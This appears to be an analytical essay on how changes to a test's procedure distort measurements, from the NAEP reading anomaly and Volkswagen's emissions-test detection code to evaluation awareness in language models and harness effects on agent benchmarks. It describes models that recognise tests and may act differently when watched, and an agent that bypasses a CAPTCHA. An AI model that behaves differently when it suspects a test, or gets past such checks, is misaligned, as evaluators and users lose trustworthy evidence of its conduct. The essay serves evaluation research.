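The best-known case in school testing concerns the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of American pupils aged 9, 13 and 17. Congress requires the assessment, and the Educational Testing Service (ETS) ran it under contract. NAEP is meant to track achievement over many years, so its successive tests form one long campaign.

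Reading scores for 9- and 17-year-olds appeared to fall steeply between 1984 and 1986. Rothman (1988) reported in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* that the officials in charge did not believe the drop and held back their trend report. Archie Lapointe, NAEP's executive director, argued that if reading had got so much worse in two years, everyone would have noticed. Scores for 13-year-olds had not declined, scores in other subjects looked normal, and neither the states nor commercial test publishers had seen a similar fall.

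The test changed in many ways between 1984 and 1986. Messick (1985), in *The 1986 NAEP Design*, set out plans for a new definition of who belonged to each age group, a single testing period in the spring instead of three during the school year, and an assessment of four subjects. Reading had been tested with writing in 1984 but was now tested with mathematics, science and computer competence, so pupils answered the old reading questions alongside different material. An expert panel appointed by the Education Department later found that the 1986 test took place 22 days earlier in the year than the 1984 test and that pupils had to answer more questions about their background.

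ETS first looked for the cause in its existing data. Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out errors in sampling, quality control and the statistical scaling of the scores. They could neither rule out the changes to the procedure nor estimate the effect of those changes. Every pupil in 1984 had taken the old test and every pupil in the 1986 results at issue had taken the new one, so the researchers could not tell whether a difference in scores came from the test or from the pupils.

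The Education Department's panel had the same difficulty, and its members disagreed. Rothman (1988), in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*, reported that most of them blamed the design and administration of the test. They noted that the gap between strong and weak pupils was much wider in 1986, and suggested that the changes had hurt the weaker pupils most. They also thought the 1984 scores might have been too high. Stricter graduation rules in 1983 may have led more weak pupils to drop out, which would have raised the average of those who remained.

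Jeanne Chall, a professor of education at Harvard, dissented, arguing that the decline was real and reflected changes in teaching, such as a move away from phonics (teaching children to read by the sounds of letters), which could have harmed weaker 9-year-olds. Edward Haertel, the panel's chairman, answered that curricula do not change that fast. Chall's explanation would also account for the wider gap between pupils, so the gap does not show which explanation is right.

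In 1988, NAEP gave both the 1984 test and the 1986 test to samples of pupils. Random assignment makes the groups taking each test equivalent on average, and if they are equivalent, any difference between their scores comes from the test. With invented numbers, suppose pupils averaged 290 on the old test in 1984 and 278 on the new one in 1986, a drop of 12 points. If pupils in 1988 average 290 on the old test and 280 on the new one, the new test lowers scores by 10 points. Assuming it had the same effect in 1986, 10 points of the drop came from the test and 2 from the pupils.

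Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) give the full analysis in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*. According to Rothman (1990), in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, they concluded that reading had declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986 and had returned to its 1984 level by 1988. Most of the apparent fall among 9- and 17-year-olds therefore seems to have come from changes to the test, and they thought the most likely reason was that pupils saw the old questions in a new context. Chall was right that there had been some decline, but it was far smaller than the first results suggested.

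ETS's first analysis had shown a slight improvement for 13-year-olds, and the later one showed a slight decline. If both are right, the new test raised their scores while lowering those of 9- and 17-year-olds. Officials had taken the normal-looking results at 13 as a sign that something was wrong with the results at 9 and 17, but the results at 13 may also have been distorted, by too little to attract attention.

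The bridge study compared two whole tests that differed in several ways, so it could not show how much each change contributed. Zwick and colleagues acknowledged that the results were "not fully understood", and NAEP left 1986 out of its published trend. Education Week (1990) therefore reported that 17-year-olds' reading improved from 1980 to 1984 and again from 1984 to 1988, without mentioning a fall in 1986.

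NAEP also changed its methods. ETS's new contract required extensive field tests of any new design, and Lapointe accepted that this would slow things down. The analysts recommended that new questions appear in two consecutive assessments before being used to measure long-term trends. Their summary was "When measuring change, do not change the measure." NAEP's technical page *Context Effects* explains that questions used to measure change now stay together in fixed blocks, with identical timing and conditions. To link two versions, NAEP prefers to compare equivalent random samples of pupils, because the alternative assumes that a question measures exactly the same thing wherever it appears.

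NAEP investigated the 1986 scores because they were implausible, and Haertel was uneasy that the problem had come to light this way. He said a test isn't doing much good if people respond to a surprising result by looking for faults in the test. If the same changes had lowered scores by a believable amount, or raised them a little, officials might well have published a false trend.

### Applying these designs to AI agents

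Mytkowicz and colleagues recorded every setup, including those where the environment size made no difference, so they could report how often a change mattered, by how much and in which direction. They could not have learned this only from cases where a researcher published a wrong speedup and later retracted it. Similarly, the 1988 comparison let ETS estimate an effect that it could not estimate from the 1984 and 1986 results alone. But these experiments measured rates for memory layouts and reading booklets, and there is no reason to expect the same rates for AI agents.

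A program in the SPEC collection computes the same thing in every setup, and only its speed varies. An agent that receives a timeout instead of a test report may do something entirely different next, which changes the starting point for each later step. Small changes in setup could therefore affect agents more than compiled programs. They could also affect agents less, since an agent can often recover from a lost result by trying again.

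Setup randomisation also needs more thought with agents. Averaging over environment sizes makes sense for perlbench, because its speed with an environment of exactly 1,260 bytes is of little interest. But a developer may intend to use an agent under one particular time limit for commands, and an average over limits from ten seconds to ten minutes would not show how the agent behaves under that limit. Averaging is more suitable for details that should not matter, such as the name of the working folder or the order in which the prompt lists the tools.

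Computing time and its cost are another obstacle. If the researchers ran both versions of perlbench three times in each of the 484 setups, they needed about 2,900 runs, or some four hours of computing at roughly five seconds per run. With an agent that takes half an hour per task, the same design would take about 60 days for a single task if the runs were done one after another. Evaluators can run many agents in parallel, but they still have to pay for every run. An agent's results also vary more between identical runs than a program's running time does.

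AI evaluators have an advantage over NAEP because they can give the same model the same task under both versions of the harness, if they reset the environment between runs and the hosted model hasn't changed. NAEP had to use separate groups of pupils and rely on the groups being similar, because pupils remember passages they have read.

The SPEC programs could not detect that someone was timing them, and the pupils knew they were taking a test in either version. If a system can distinguish a test from ordinary use and behaves differently in the two, changing the procedure may also change whether it detects the test.

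## Systems that behave differently when they detect a test

On 18 September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of using software that recognised official emissions tests. During a test, the diesel cars kept their nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions within the legal limit. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times that limit. A laboratory could make such a car's emissions rise just by changing the test procedure enough that the software no longer recognised it. A test cue is a feature that lets the tested system distinguish a test from ordinary use, and even a small change in procedure can add or remove one.

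### How the engine software recognised a test

In an official test, the car stands on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. A driver follows a fixed sequence of speeds, called a test cycle. The American cycle, FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 km. Regulators publish these cycles to let any laboratory repeat the test, so manufacturers know them too.

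In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues (2017) worked out what Volkswagen's software did by analysing the code in Bosch's engine control unit. They also used Bosch design documents that circulate among car tuners. They could not prove the documents were genuine, but the key parts matched the code.

The software stored its conclusion in a variable called the "acoustic condition", where 1 meant test mode and 0 meant normal driving. A car could enter test mode only when the engine started, and only if temperatures and air pressure were within very wide limits. In one version, the coolant, fuel and oil could each be anywhere between −50 and 140°C, so most ordinary journeys would also have begun in test mode. The software then looked for signs that the car was not in a test.

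One sign was the distance the car had covered. From 2007, the software contained pairs of curves, most of which matched known test cycles. Each pair gave the shortest and longest distance that a car on the cycle could have covered by a given time. If d(s) is the distance after s seconds, and L<sub>i</sub> and U<sub>i</sub> are the lower and upper curves of profile i, this check kept the car in test mode at time t as long as at least one profile satisfied

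L<sub>i</sub>(s) ≤ d(s) ≤ U<sub>i</sub>(s) for every s up to t.

As an invented example, suppose the only remaining profile allows a distance of 1.8 to 2.4 km after 400 seconds. A car that has covered 2.1 km stays in test mode, while one that has covered 3 km switches to normal driving until the next engine start. If the laboratory raises every speed by 10%, the first car covers 2.31 km and still stays in test mode. A change in procedure therefore has no effect until it takes the car outside the curves, at which point the car immediately switches to normal driving.

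Early versions with this check had seven profiles, and later ones had ten. Three of the ten also required the steering wheel to stay within 20 degrees of straight ahead, apart from brief movements, because nobody needs to steer on a dynamometer. Some profiles were loose, and one matched ten different test cycles. Loose profiles suited the manufacturer because a car that left test mode in the laboratory could fail, whereas staying in test mode on an ordinary road only made it run cleaner for a while.

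The engine software used the acoustic condition to choose between two sets of settings, which could change the fuel injection and how much exhaust gas went back into the engine. Recirculating exhaust gas reduces NOx but produces more soot, which wears out the particulate filter. Contag and colleagues cite a complaint in which New York's attorney general said Volkswagen's filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles under normal load, when it had to last 120,000.

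Software that reduces emission controls in normal use is called a defeat device, and it can rely on simple cues. In the early 1990s, General Motors sold Cadillacs that changed their fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on, because official tests took place with it off. In the Fiat 500X, Contag and colleagues found a timer that made the car clean its NOx trap less often once the engine had run for 1,600 seconds, longer than most official tests. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesels could detect a laboratory test. The researchers also searched 926 versions of engine software, mostly from the Volkswagen group, and found potential defeat devices in 406.

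### The gap between laboratory and road

Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, measured the difference between road and laboratory emissions before anyone outside the company could explain it. They drove three diesel cars over five routes in California with portable measuring equipment on board. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx standard of about 0.043 grams per kilometre, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the standard. On the official test cycle in a California laboratory, both were below the standard, at 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre respectively. The first car therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx on the road as in the laboratory.

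According to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015), both cars were Volkswagens, and the EPA credited the study with raising questions about their emissions. But the road measurements alone could not show that the cars were detecting tests, because hills, traffic and weather can also affect emissions. The third car met the standard on most routes but exceeded it about tenfold on hilly rural roads. The second Volkswagen met the standard on flat stretches of motorway under cruise control. To find out whether a car detects a test, investigators need to change the cues that might reveal one while keeping the driving as similar as possible.

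### Varying the official cycle

After the scandal, the UK government tested 38 popular diesel cars from hire fleets. The Department for Transport's *Vehicle Emissions Testing Programme* (2016) gives the results, and a companion volume, *Vehicle Emissions Testing Programme – Data*, explains the purpose of each test. The official European cycle has four slow urban sections followed by a faster one, and the testers altered it in several ways.

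| Change to the official test | Cue it was meant to remove |
|---|---|
| Start with a warm engine | The prescribed preparation of the car |
| Run two cycles without stopping the engine | The usual length of a test |
| Drive the fast section first | The usual distance at each point in time |
| Drive the cycle on a track | The absence of normal steering and wheel-speed signals |
| Raise the steady speeds by 10% on the track | The exact pattern of speeds |

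The testers first tried the method on a Skoda that Volkswagen, its parent company, had identified as having the software. Its emissions stayed relatively low with a warm engine and the sections in the usual order, but were much higher when the fast section came first. A newer Volkswagen Golf showed no significant difference between the two orders.

The Skoda result fits what Contag and colleagues found in the code. A warm start did not remove the cue, because the software accepted very high initial engine temperatures. Changing the order removed it, because the car then covered too much distance too early. A single 20-minute cycle would end before the Fiat's 1,600-second limit, but two cycles in a row would exceed it. The UK sample did not include a Fiat.

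The Department for Transport found no evidence that cars from outside the Volkswagen group detected the test cycle, but their emissions also depended heavily on how they were tested. Cars built to the newer Euro 6 standard, which allows 80 mg of NOx per kilometre, averaged 41 mg/km in the official test and 78 mg/km in the laboratory after a warm start. On a track, again with warm engines, they averaged about four and a half times their warm laboratory result, and on public roads they averaged 500 mg/km. Cars built to the older Euro 5 standard, which allows 180 mg/km, averaged 1,135 mg/km on the road.

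Manufacturers said they reduced exhaust recirculation in cold weather to prevent deposits from damaging the engine. The laboratory was between 20 and 30°C, whereas the track and road tests took place in late autumn and winter. The measuring equipment and a passenger added about 220 kg to a car's weight, which the department estimated could raise NOx by up to 10%. These cars could behave differently in a test without detecting the test, because the test conditions affected the engine.

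If a laboratory had switched from a cold to a warm start halfway through a campaign, the average for Euro 6 cars would have nearly doubled, apparently without any detection software. The reversed cycle gives better evidence of detection because it keeps the warm start, speeds and total distance the same. But a negative result rules out detection only through the cues that the testers changed. The *Vehicle Market Surveillance Unit* results for 2021 show that UK officials still ran the warm-start test as an extra check, although it had no legal limit.

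### Three claims about language models

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or measured, that it is probably in a test. Researchers use the term for findings that support quite different claims:

- A model can classify transcripts as tests or ordinary use when someone asks it to.
- A model says during a run, without a prompt, that it may be in a test.
- A model acts differently because it recognises a test.

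Showing that a model can recognize a test, or that it writes about being tested, does not establish that it behaves differently as a result. Only a change in behavior makes the test result misleading about ordinary use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 identified alignment tests from transcripts and often understood their purpose. Models also sometimes say, without being asked, that they may be being tested, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on the web-browsing benchmark BrowseComp.

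*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. The evaluator only needed to doubt that its results would carry over to ordinary use, not to show that the model had behaved differently.

### The same tasks in a more realistic harness

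In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models working as research assistants would sabotage AI safety research. They tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5. They started from Petri, an open-source tool in which a second model plays the user and invents the results of the tested model's commands. These results sometimes looked fake, and the tested model's tools could be suspiciously convenient.

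The researchers built a more realistic scaffold on top of Petri by copying the tools, request patterns and context management of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. To separate cues in the task from cues in the environment, they summarised tasks from records of their own staff using Claude Code and ran those tasks again in the new scaffold. They then showed each model a real record and a simulated one and asked it to pick the test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best, the early Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

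The scaffold had therefore removed most of the environmental cues that these models could use. Some of the remaining accuracy may have come from writing style, because all the real records came from Sonnet 4.5, while each model had produced the simulated records it judged. In the sabotage scenarios, the models could still tell the simulated records from the real ones. The task was the more likely cue there, since staff rarely ask a coding agent to do that kind of research.

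Souly and colleagues point out that a cue in the task does not necessarily invalidate a test. If people give the model the same unusual task in real use, it may again suspect a test and could behave as it did in the test. A fake-looking command result is worse because it will be missing in real use.

The researchers also ran the sabotage scenarios in both the original Petri and their own scaffold. Sonnet 4.5 judged the records from their scaffold less test-like 74% of the time, and every model they compared mentioned tests less often in it. Even there, Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases without a reasoning step and 36.3% with one. The early Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% and 17.1% of cases, respectively.

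In the comparison between scaffolds, the model playing the user can roll the conversation back and try again, and it often does so after the tested model mentions a test. Souly and colleagues compared only the last branch of each conversation, so a scaffold could show a lower rate of these mentions either because it was more convincing or because the simulated user found a branch where the tested model didn't mention a test. They expected the second effect to be small.

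Changing how realistic a test is can also change the task. In some versions, the simulated user had instructions to look for misalignment. This user sometimes turned a harmless task about improving a model's maths into one about getting the model to solve pupils' homework instead of teaching them, and the tested model sometimes refused. If evaluators removed that instruction halfway through a campaign, the tested model might refuse less often because the tasks were less objectionable, even if it suspected a test just as often.

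The researchers found no confirmed sabotage in either condition. The experiment therefore shows that a harness can change how often models recognise or mention a test, but it cannot show an effect on sabotage. A model that would sabotage research only when confident it would go unnoticed could also have produced these results.

### Recognition that a model does not state

Heidari and colleagues looked for evaluation awareness inside six open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They used 16 pairs of prompts that set the same task, where one prompt mentioned a real user and the other an evaluator. For each pair they recorded the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes at each layer while processing text. If a(x) stands for the activations at the end of prompt x, the average difference gives a direction:

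v = (1/16) ∑<sub>i</sub> [a(real-use prompt i) − a(test prompt i)].

They scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along this direction. At each model's best layer, a randomly chosen real conversation scored higher than a randomly chosen benchmark question more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The conversations and benchmark questions also differed in topic, style and length, which could explain some of this. The researchers thought these differences were unlikely to be the main reason, because the 16 pairs that defined the direction matched closely in those respects.

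The models rarely stated that they were in a test. Heidari and colleagues gave each one 1,000 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to be dishonest, and sampled three answers per prompt. Another model rated each answer from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (adapting strategically to a test). At least 93.9% of each model's 3,000 answers scored 0, and at most six scored 3.

Prompts with a stronger internal signal were not much more likely to produce such statements. The absolute rank correlation stayed below 0.19 across all models and layers, and for four of the six models the highest value was no better than that of a random direction. An evaluator who searches the logs for words such as "test" before and after a harness change could therefore find no difference even if the internal signal had changed.

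The researchers then steered four of the models by adding the direction to their activations as they wrote their answers. Steering towards the test side raised the average rating by as much as 1.5 points for Qwen3-8B and about 0.2 for Olmo3-32B. Qwen3-32B gave irregular results and often returned nothing. Steering therefore changed what some models said about tests. The researchers did not score the answers for honesty, so they did not measure whether awareness changed the behaviour that MASK examines.

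### Whether recognition changes what a model does

In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), Abdelnabi and Salem used steering to study the final action as well. In one example, a model refused a hypothetical harmful request but carried it out after they steered it away from test awareness. In another, steering towards awareness turned a refusal into compliance. The request was the same with and without steering, so a difference in the task cannot explain the change. These individual examples show that the effect can go in either direction, but not how often it occurs, and steering may affect more than test awareness.

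Other researchers disagree about the size of the effect. Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour*, and another by Deckenbach and colleagues, *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer*. Both could be right for different models and tasks. Schoen and colleagues (2025) reported evidence that recognising a test made models less likely to act covertly.

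Comparing runs that mention a test with runs that don't is weaker evidence. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2% of 500 runs in a crude scenario and 12% of 500 runs in a realistic one. It mentions a test in 60% of the crude runs and 10% of the realistic ones, but within each scenario it breaks the rule equally often whether or not it mentions a test. Across all 1,000 runs, the model breaks the rule in 3.4% of those that mention a test and 8.9% of the others. Mentioning a test appears to reduce rule-breaking, but the difference comes entirely from the scenarios.

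If recognition does affect behaviour, the effect of a harness change depends on two quantities. Let p be the share of runs in which the model recognises a test, b<sub>1</sub> the rate of some behaviour in those runs, and b<sub>0</sub> the rate in the others. The overall rate is

r = p · b<sub>1</sub> + (1 − p) · b<sub>0</sub>.

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of the runs where it recognises a test and 30% of the others. If a more realistic harness lowers the recognition rate from 40% to 20%, the overall rate of rule-breaking rises from 22% to 26%. The rise is only four percentage points, although recognition has halved and makes a large difference in each run. This calculation assumes that the new harness affects behaviour only through recognition. Evaluators cannot observe the recognition rate directly, and counting the runs in which the model says it is being tested may greatly underestimate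 it.

The change was much easier to detect in the Skoda. Changing the order of the cycle reduced p from almost 1 to 0, and the difference was visible in a single pair of runs. Evaluators would need many runs to detect a four-point change in a language model.

### Written rules and learned differences

The comparison with Volkswagen is imperfect because a language model can distinguish tests from ordinary use without anyone programming it to. In Volkswagen's case, Bosch's engineers wrote code to recognise a test, and Volkswagen chose settings that matched official test cycles. Finding the distinction inside a language model is therefore no evidence that its developer wanted to cheat.

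The distinction between tests and real use can appear in a model without a deliberate rule. Heidari and colleagues examined the Olmo3 models at several stages of training and could separate test prompts from real conversations in the base version, before any training to act as an assistant. The separation became clearer after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. At that stage, the share of the smaller model's answers that showed some sign of test awareness rose from 0.5% to 3.7%. The base model may have learned the difference from benchmark questions and discussions of AI testing in its training text, though the experiment did not examine this.

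A language model may learn to distinguish tests from real use without this affecting its actions, whereas Volkswagen's variable existed to control the engine. Contag and colleagues could read the permitted distances and steering angles in the code, and so predict which changes of procedure would switch a car out of test mode. A language model's weights contain no such readable list, so an evaluator who changes a prompt or replaces a simulated tool cannot look up whether the model used that detail to recognize the test.

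## Controlled experiments on AI agents

Researchers can measure how a harness affects an agent by running the same model on the same tasks under different harnesses. Several groups did so in 2026 and found that changing the harness shifted scores by anywhere from less than one percentage point to almost forty.

### More memory for the same agent

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment that varied only the computing resources available to the agent. While running Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, Anthropic's engineers noticed that their scores didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of the tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

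The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Every task runs in a container, a sandbox with its own share of a machine. The software that manages containers has separate settings for the amount it reserves and the limit at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a momentary spike in memory use could end a run. The company hosting the leaderboard's runs followed the same written specification but let containers exceed the recommended amount temporarily.

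The engineers then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks.

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | Just under 2 points higher, within noise (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

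If resources made no difference, a gap as large as six points would arise by chance in fewer than one experiment in a hundred.

Increasing memory to three times the recommended amount mainly removed spurious failures. Infrastructure errors fell by 3.7 points, but the success rate barely changed because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Increasing memory further reduced errors by only another 1.6 points but raised the success rate by almost 4. Preventing crashes could explain at most 1.6 points of that rise, so the rest must have come from tasks that agents had previously failed without a crash.

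With more memory, agents could use solutions that the tighter limit had ruled out, such as installing large packages or running memory-intensive test suites. One task requires the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on each other. Some models start by installing the usual Python data science packages, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory before they write any code. Other models write the mathematics from scratch, which works under either limit. A tight limit therefore favours models that happen to try the lower-memory approach first.

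The point at which extra memory makes a test easier depends on the benchmark. Anthropic also varied the memory on 227 SWE-bench problems, running each ten times, and found that providing five times the baseline memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. The effect on its other models was in the same direction but differed in size, and it hasn't rigorously tested other companies' models. An evaluator who raises the memory limit mid-campaign to stop crashes may only fix the crashes or may also make the test easier, depending on how far the limit is raised.

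### Replacing the whole scaffold

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) changed much more at once. They ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, under three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a larger benchmark related to Terminal-Bench. They ran each combination once per task, for 300 runs in total. The instructions were nearly identical and every run had a 15-minute limit, but each harness kept its own tools, context management and retry logic.

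| Harness | Tasks solved, Qwen | Tasks solved, MiniMax | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 | 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,000 | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000 | 1,547,000 |

For a given model, the scores differed by 0 to 8 points. Eight points is four of the 50 tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from 0 to 18 points, so the experiment can't rule out a large effect. In the paper's breakdown of failures, four of the six combinations have one or two fewer solved tasks than the scores imply, which would make the largest gap 10 points.

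The difference in tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) is far larger. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, but its runs had only about 1.2 times as many turns, so most of the difference came from the amount of text in each turn. Some of it may come from counting, since the harnesses report tokens differently, which Vats and Golev list as a possible cause. Their confidence intervals don't cover that kind of error.

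The agents also failed in different ways under different harnesses. Across the two models, they submitted a plausible but wrong solution 14 times, all under OpenHands-SDK. Runs under OpenCode hit the time limit more often, but this is weaker evidence of different behaviour because OpenCode had no turn limit, while the other two harnesses stopped after 40 turns.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found much larger gaps in scores. GAIA is a benchmark for general assistants, with questions that may require searching the web, reading files and reasoning through several steps. Starace preregistered the hypotheses and analysis, then ran five models under three scaffolds on 139 questions, with up to three attempts at each. The baseline scaffold, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and action in a single loop. Another splits the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that reviews progress.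 In the third, the model writes a plan without using tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

The largest gap was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where it scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. These figures exclude runs that hit a software fault in the connection to Anthropic's models. Counting those runs as failures halves the gap to 14 points. The fault mostly affected the two planning scaffolds, so counting the runs as failures probably understates how well those scaffolds work, but excluding those runs could remove some of the harder questions from the scaffolds' averages.

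Starace had intended to give every scaffold the same tools, but ReAct got a web browser where the others had a search tool, and it had no text editor. For Opus, the odds of a correct answer were roughly 3.3 and 3.6 times as high with the two planning scaffolds as with ReAct. Because these increases are similar, the tools could explain much of the 28-point difference. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, provides clearer evidence that the structure matters. On the easier questions, it scored only 22.6% with the plan-then-execute scaffold, clearly below its score with the planner, actor and rater scaffold, which had the same tools.

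Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) appear to have found the opposite in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They repaired a widely used benchmark of long software tasks, then ran three open-weight models on all 642 tasks under three scaffolds. The mini-swe-agent scaffold gives the model only a shell and kills any command that runs longer than 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode have additional tools for reading, searching and editing files, and don't limit how long a command can run. GLM-5.3 solved 95.6% to 96.6% of the tasks, depending on the scaffold, and Kimi K3 solved 96.0% to 97.7%. Only the third model, Inkling, varied much, from 84.1% under Pi to 91.6% under OpenCode.

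In the same study, the task accounted for 31.7% of the variation between solved and failed runs, the model for 2.65% and the scaffold for 0.29%. Particular combinations of model and scaffold accounted for another 0.36%. The remaining 65% came from other sources, including chance differences between runs.

### What the agents did differently

mini-swe-agent has the same 30-second limit as the earlier example of an agent fixing a bug, and agents again sometimes ran commands in the background and waited for the results. Dan and colleagues found that mini-swe-agent wasn't consistently worse than scaffolds without the limit. Inkling's solve rate was 5.8 points higher with it than with Pi, which has no limit. The scaffolds differ in too many other ways to isolate the limit's effect.

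Two runs in Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), *Finding the Right Fit*, show more directly how a time limit can change an agent's later steps. Kimi K3 had to move text in an image using the image editor GIMP. Under both PI (the same harness as Pi above) and openJiuwen, it started GIMP without telling it to quit, so the command never finished. PI had no default time limit, and the agent received nothing more before the run ended after 40 minutes without an output file.

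Under openJiuwen, the shell stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi then worked out that its script hadn't told GIMP to quit, found that the program had already saved the image, checked it and passed the task in 11 minutes. Two earlier GIMP attempts in this run had crashed with error messages, so the runs already differed before the command hung. It was also lucky that GIMP had saved the image before hanging. But PI's agent had no chance to recover because it never got control back.

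PI's lack of a time limit mattered less for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which set its own limit on more than half of its shell commands. Other harness rules mostly affected Kimi. OpenHands stops a run after several identical failed actions, and 48 of the 55 runs it stopped were Kimi's. In each of those 48, Kimi had repeated an edit command that lacked a required part. Only one of the 55 runs scored above zero.

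In another task, Li and colleagues found that an automatic message changed whether an agent bypassed a CAPTCHA, a check meant to keep out automated programs. GPT-6 Astra encountered the CAPTCHA under three harnesses, and each time it stopped and asked the user to complete it. PI and DeepSeek Harness ended the run there. The openJiuwen harness twice sent an automatic message telling the agent to continue the original task. The agent then installed speech-recognition software, transcribed the audio version of the CAPTCHA and passed it.

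The agent scored 1 under openJiuwen and 0 under the other two harnesses, although many developers would prefer it to stop and ask. The message appeared in 9 of that model's 120 benchmark tasks, and this task was the only one where it led to a different outcome from both other harnesses. An evaluator who added such a message halfway through a campaign might therefore see almost no change in the average score and miss an important change in behaviour.

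### Why the estimates differ

The 0.3% and the 28 points are different kinds of measurement. A share of variance is a squared quantity, so it looks small even when the gap in scores is large enough to matter. Suppose half of all runs use one scaffold and half another, their success rates differ by d, and the overall success rate is p. The scaffold's share of the variance is then

(d/2)² / [p(1 − p)].

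If the scaffolds solve 95% and 91% of the tasks, the difference d is 0.04, the mean p is 0.93, and the scaffold accounts for about 0.6% of the variance in outcomes. Even the gap between 56% and 84% would account for only about 9%. In the experiment by Dan and colleagues, the three scaffolds averaged 94.3%, 92.2% and 95.2% over the three models. That three-point spread could change the order on many leaderboards, but it accounts for only 0.29% of the variance. Tasks account for much more because some are easy for every agent and others are hard for almost all of them.

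How much a harness can improve a score also depends on the benchmark. If a model already solves 96% of the tasks, a better harness can add at most four percentage points. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models under seven harnesses on 274 office, software and other general tasks. Dan and colleagues and Li and colleagues also tested two of these models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, so those models' results can be compared across benchmarks.

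| Benchmark | Study | Harnesses compared | GLM-5.3, lowest to highest score | Kimi K3, lowest to highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Dan and colleagues | 3 | 95.6 to 96.6 | 96.0 to 97.7 |
| Harness-Bench, general tasks | Yao and colleagues | 7 | 61.8 to 70.3 | 60.0 to 69.5 |
| TUA-Bench | Li and colleagues | 4 | 53.6 to 63.0 | 50.5 to 64.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | Li and colleagues | 4 | 31.7 to 42.9 | 11.1 to 28.6 |

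The same two models' scores varied by one or two points on SWE-Bench Pro V2 and by 8 to 18 points elsewhere. Some of this difference is chance, because Terminal-Bench 4 has only 63 tasks in this comparison, each with a single counted run, and the gap between the best and worst of several noisy scores tends to exaggerate the real difference. The studies also used different harnesses.

The evidence from Claude Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench 4 is stronger. It solved 36 of the 63 tasks under OpenHands and 19 under PI, a drop of 27 percentage points. Treating the two sets of runs as independent gives a standard error of about 8.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, even though this was one of the largest gaps among many comparisons. GPT-6 Astra solved more tasks under PI (38) than under OpenHands (31), but that difference could easily be chance. Claude scored higher than GPT under OpenHands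 but much lower under PI.

The effect also depends on how different the scaffolds are and how well they suit the model. In the Harness-Bench study, the gap between a model's best and worst harness was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the ten models. For the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, it was 39.2 points (65.1 under OpenCode and 25.9 under Goose). Yao and colleagues traced part of this gap to problems with tool selection in paired runs. A model that can't reliably use a harness's tools may fail for reasons largely unrelated to the task.

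Researchers disagree about whether stronger models are less sensitive to the harness. Yao and colleagues found that models with higher average scores tended to vary less between harnesses, with a rank correlation of −0.76. Starace had predicted the same pattern but found it only on the easier questions, and only after excluding the runs with the software fault. On the harder questions, Opus, the most capable of the three Claude models in the study, varied the most. The choice of measure may explain part of the disagreement. Harness-Bench gives partial credit. The average score of its best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, varied little between harnesses, but the share of tasks the model completed in full varied by 9 points.

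### Whether the ranking survives

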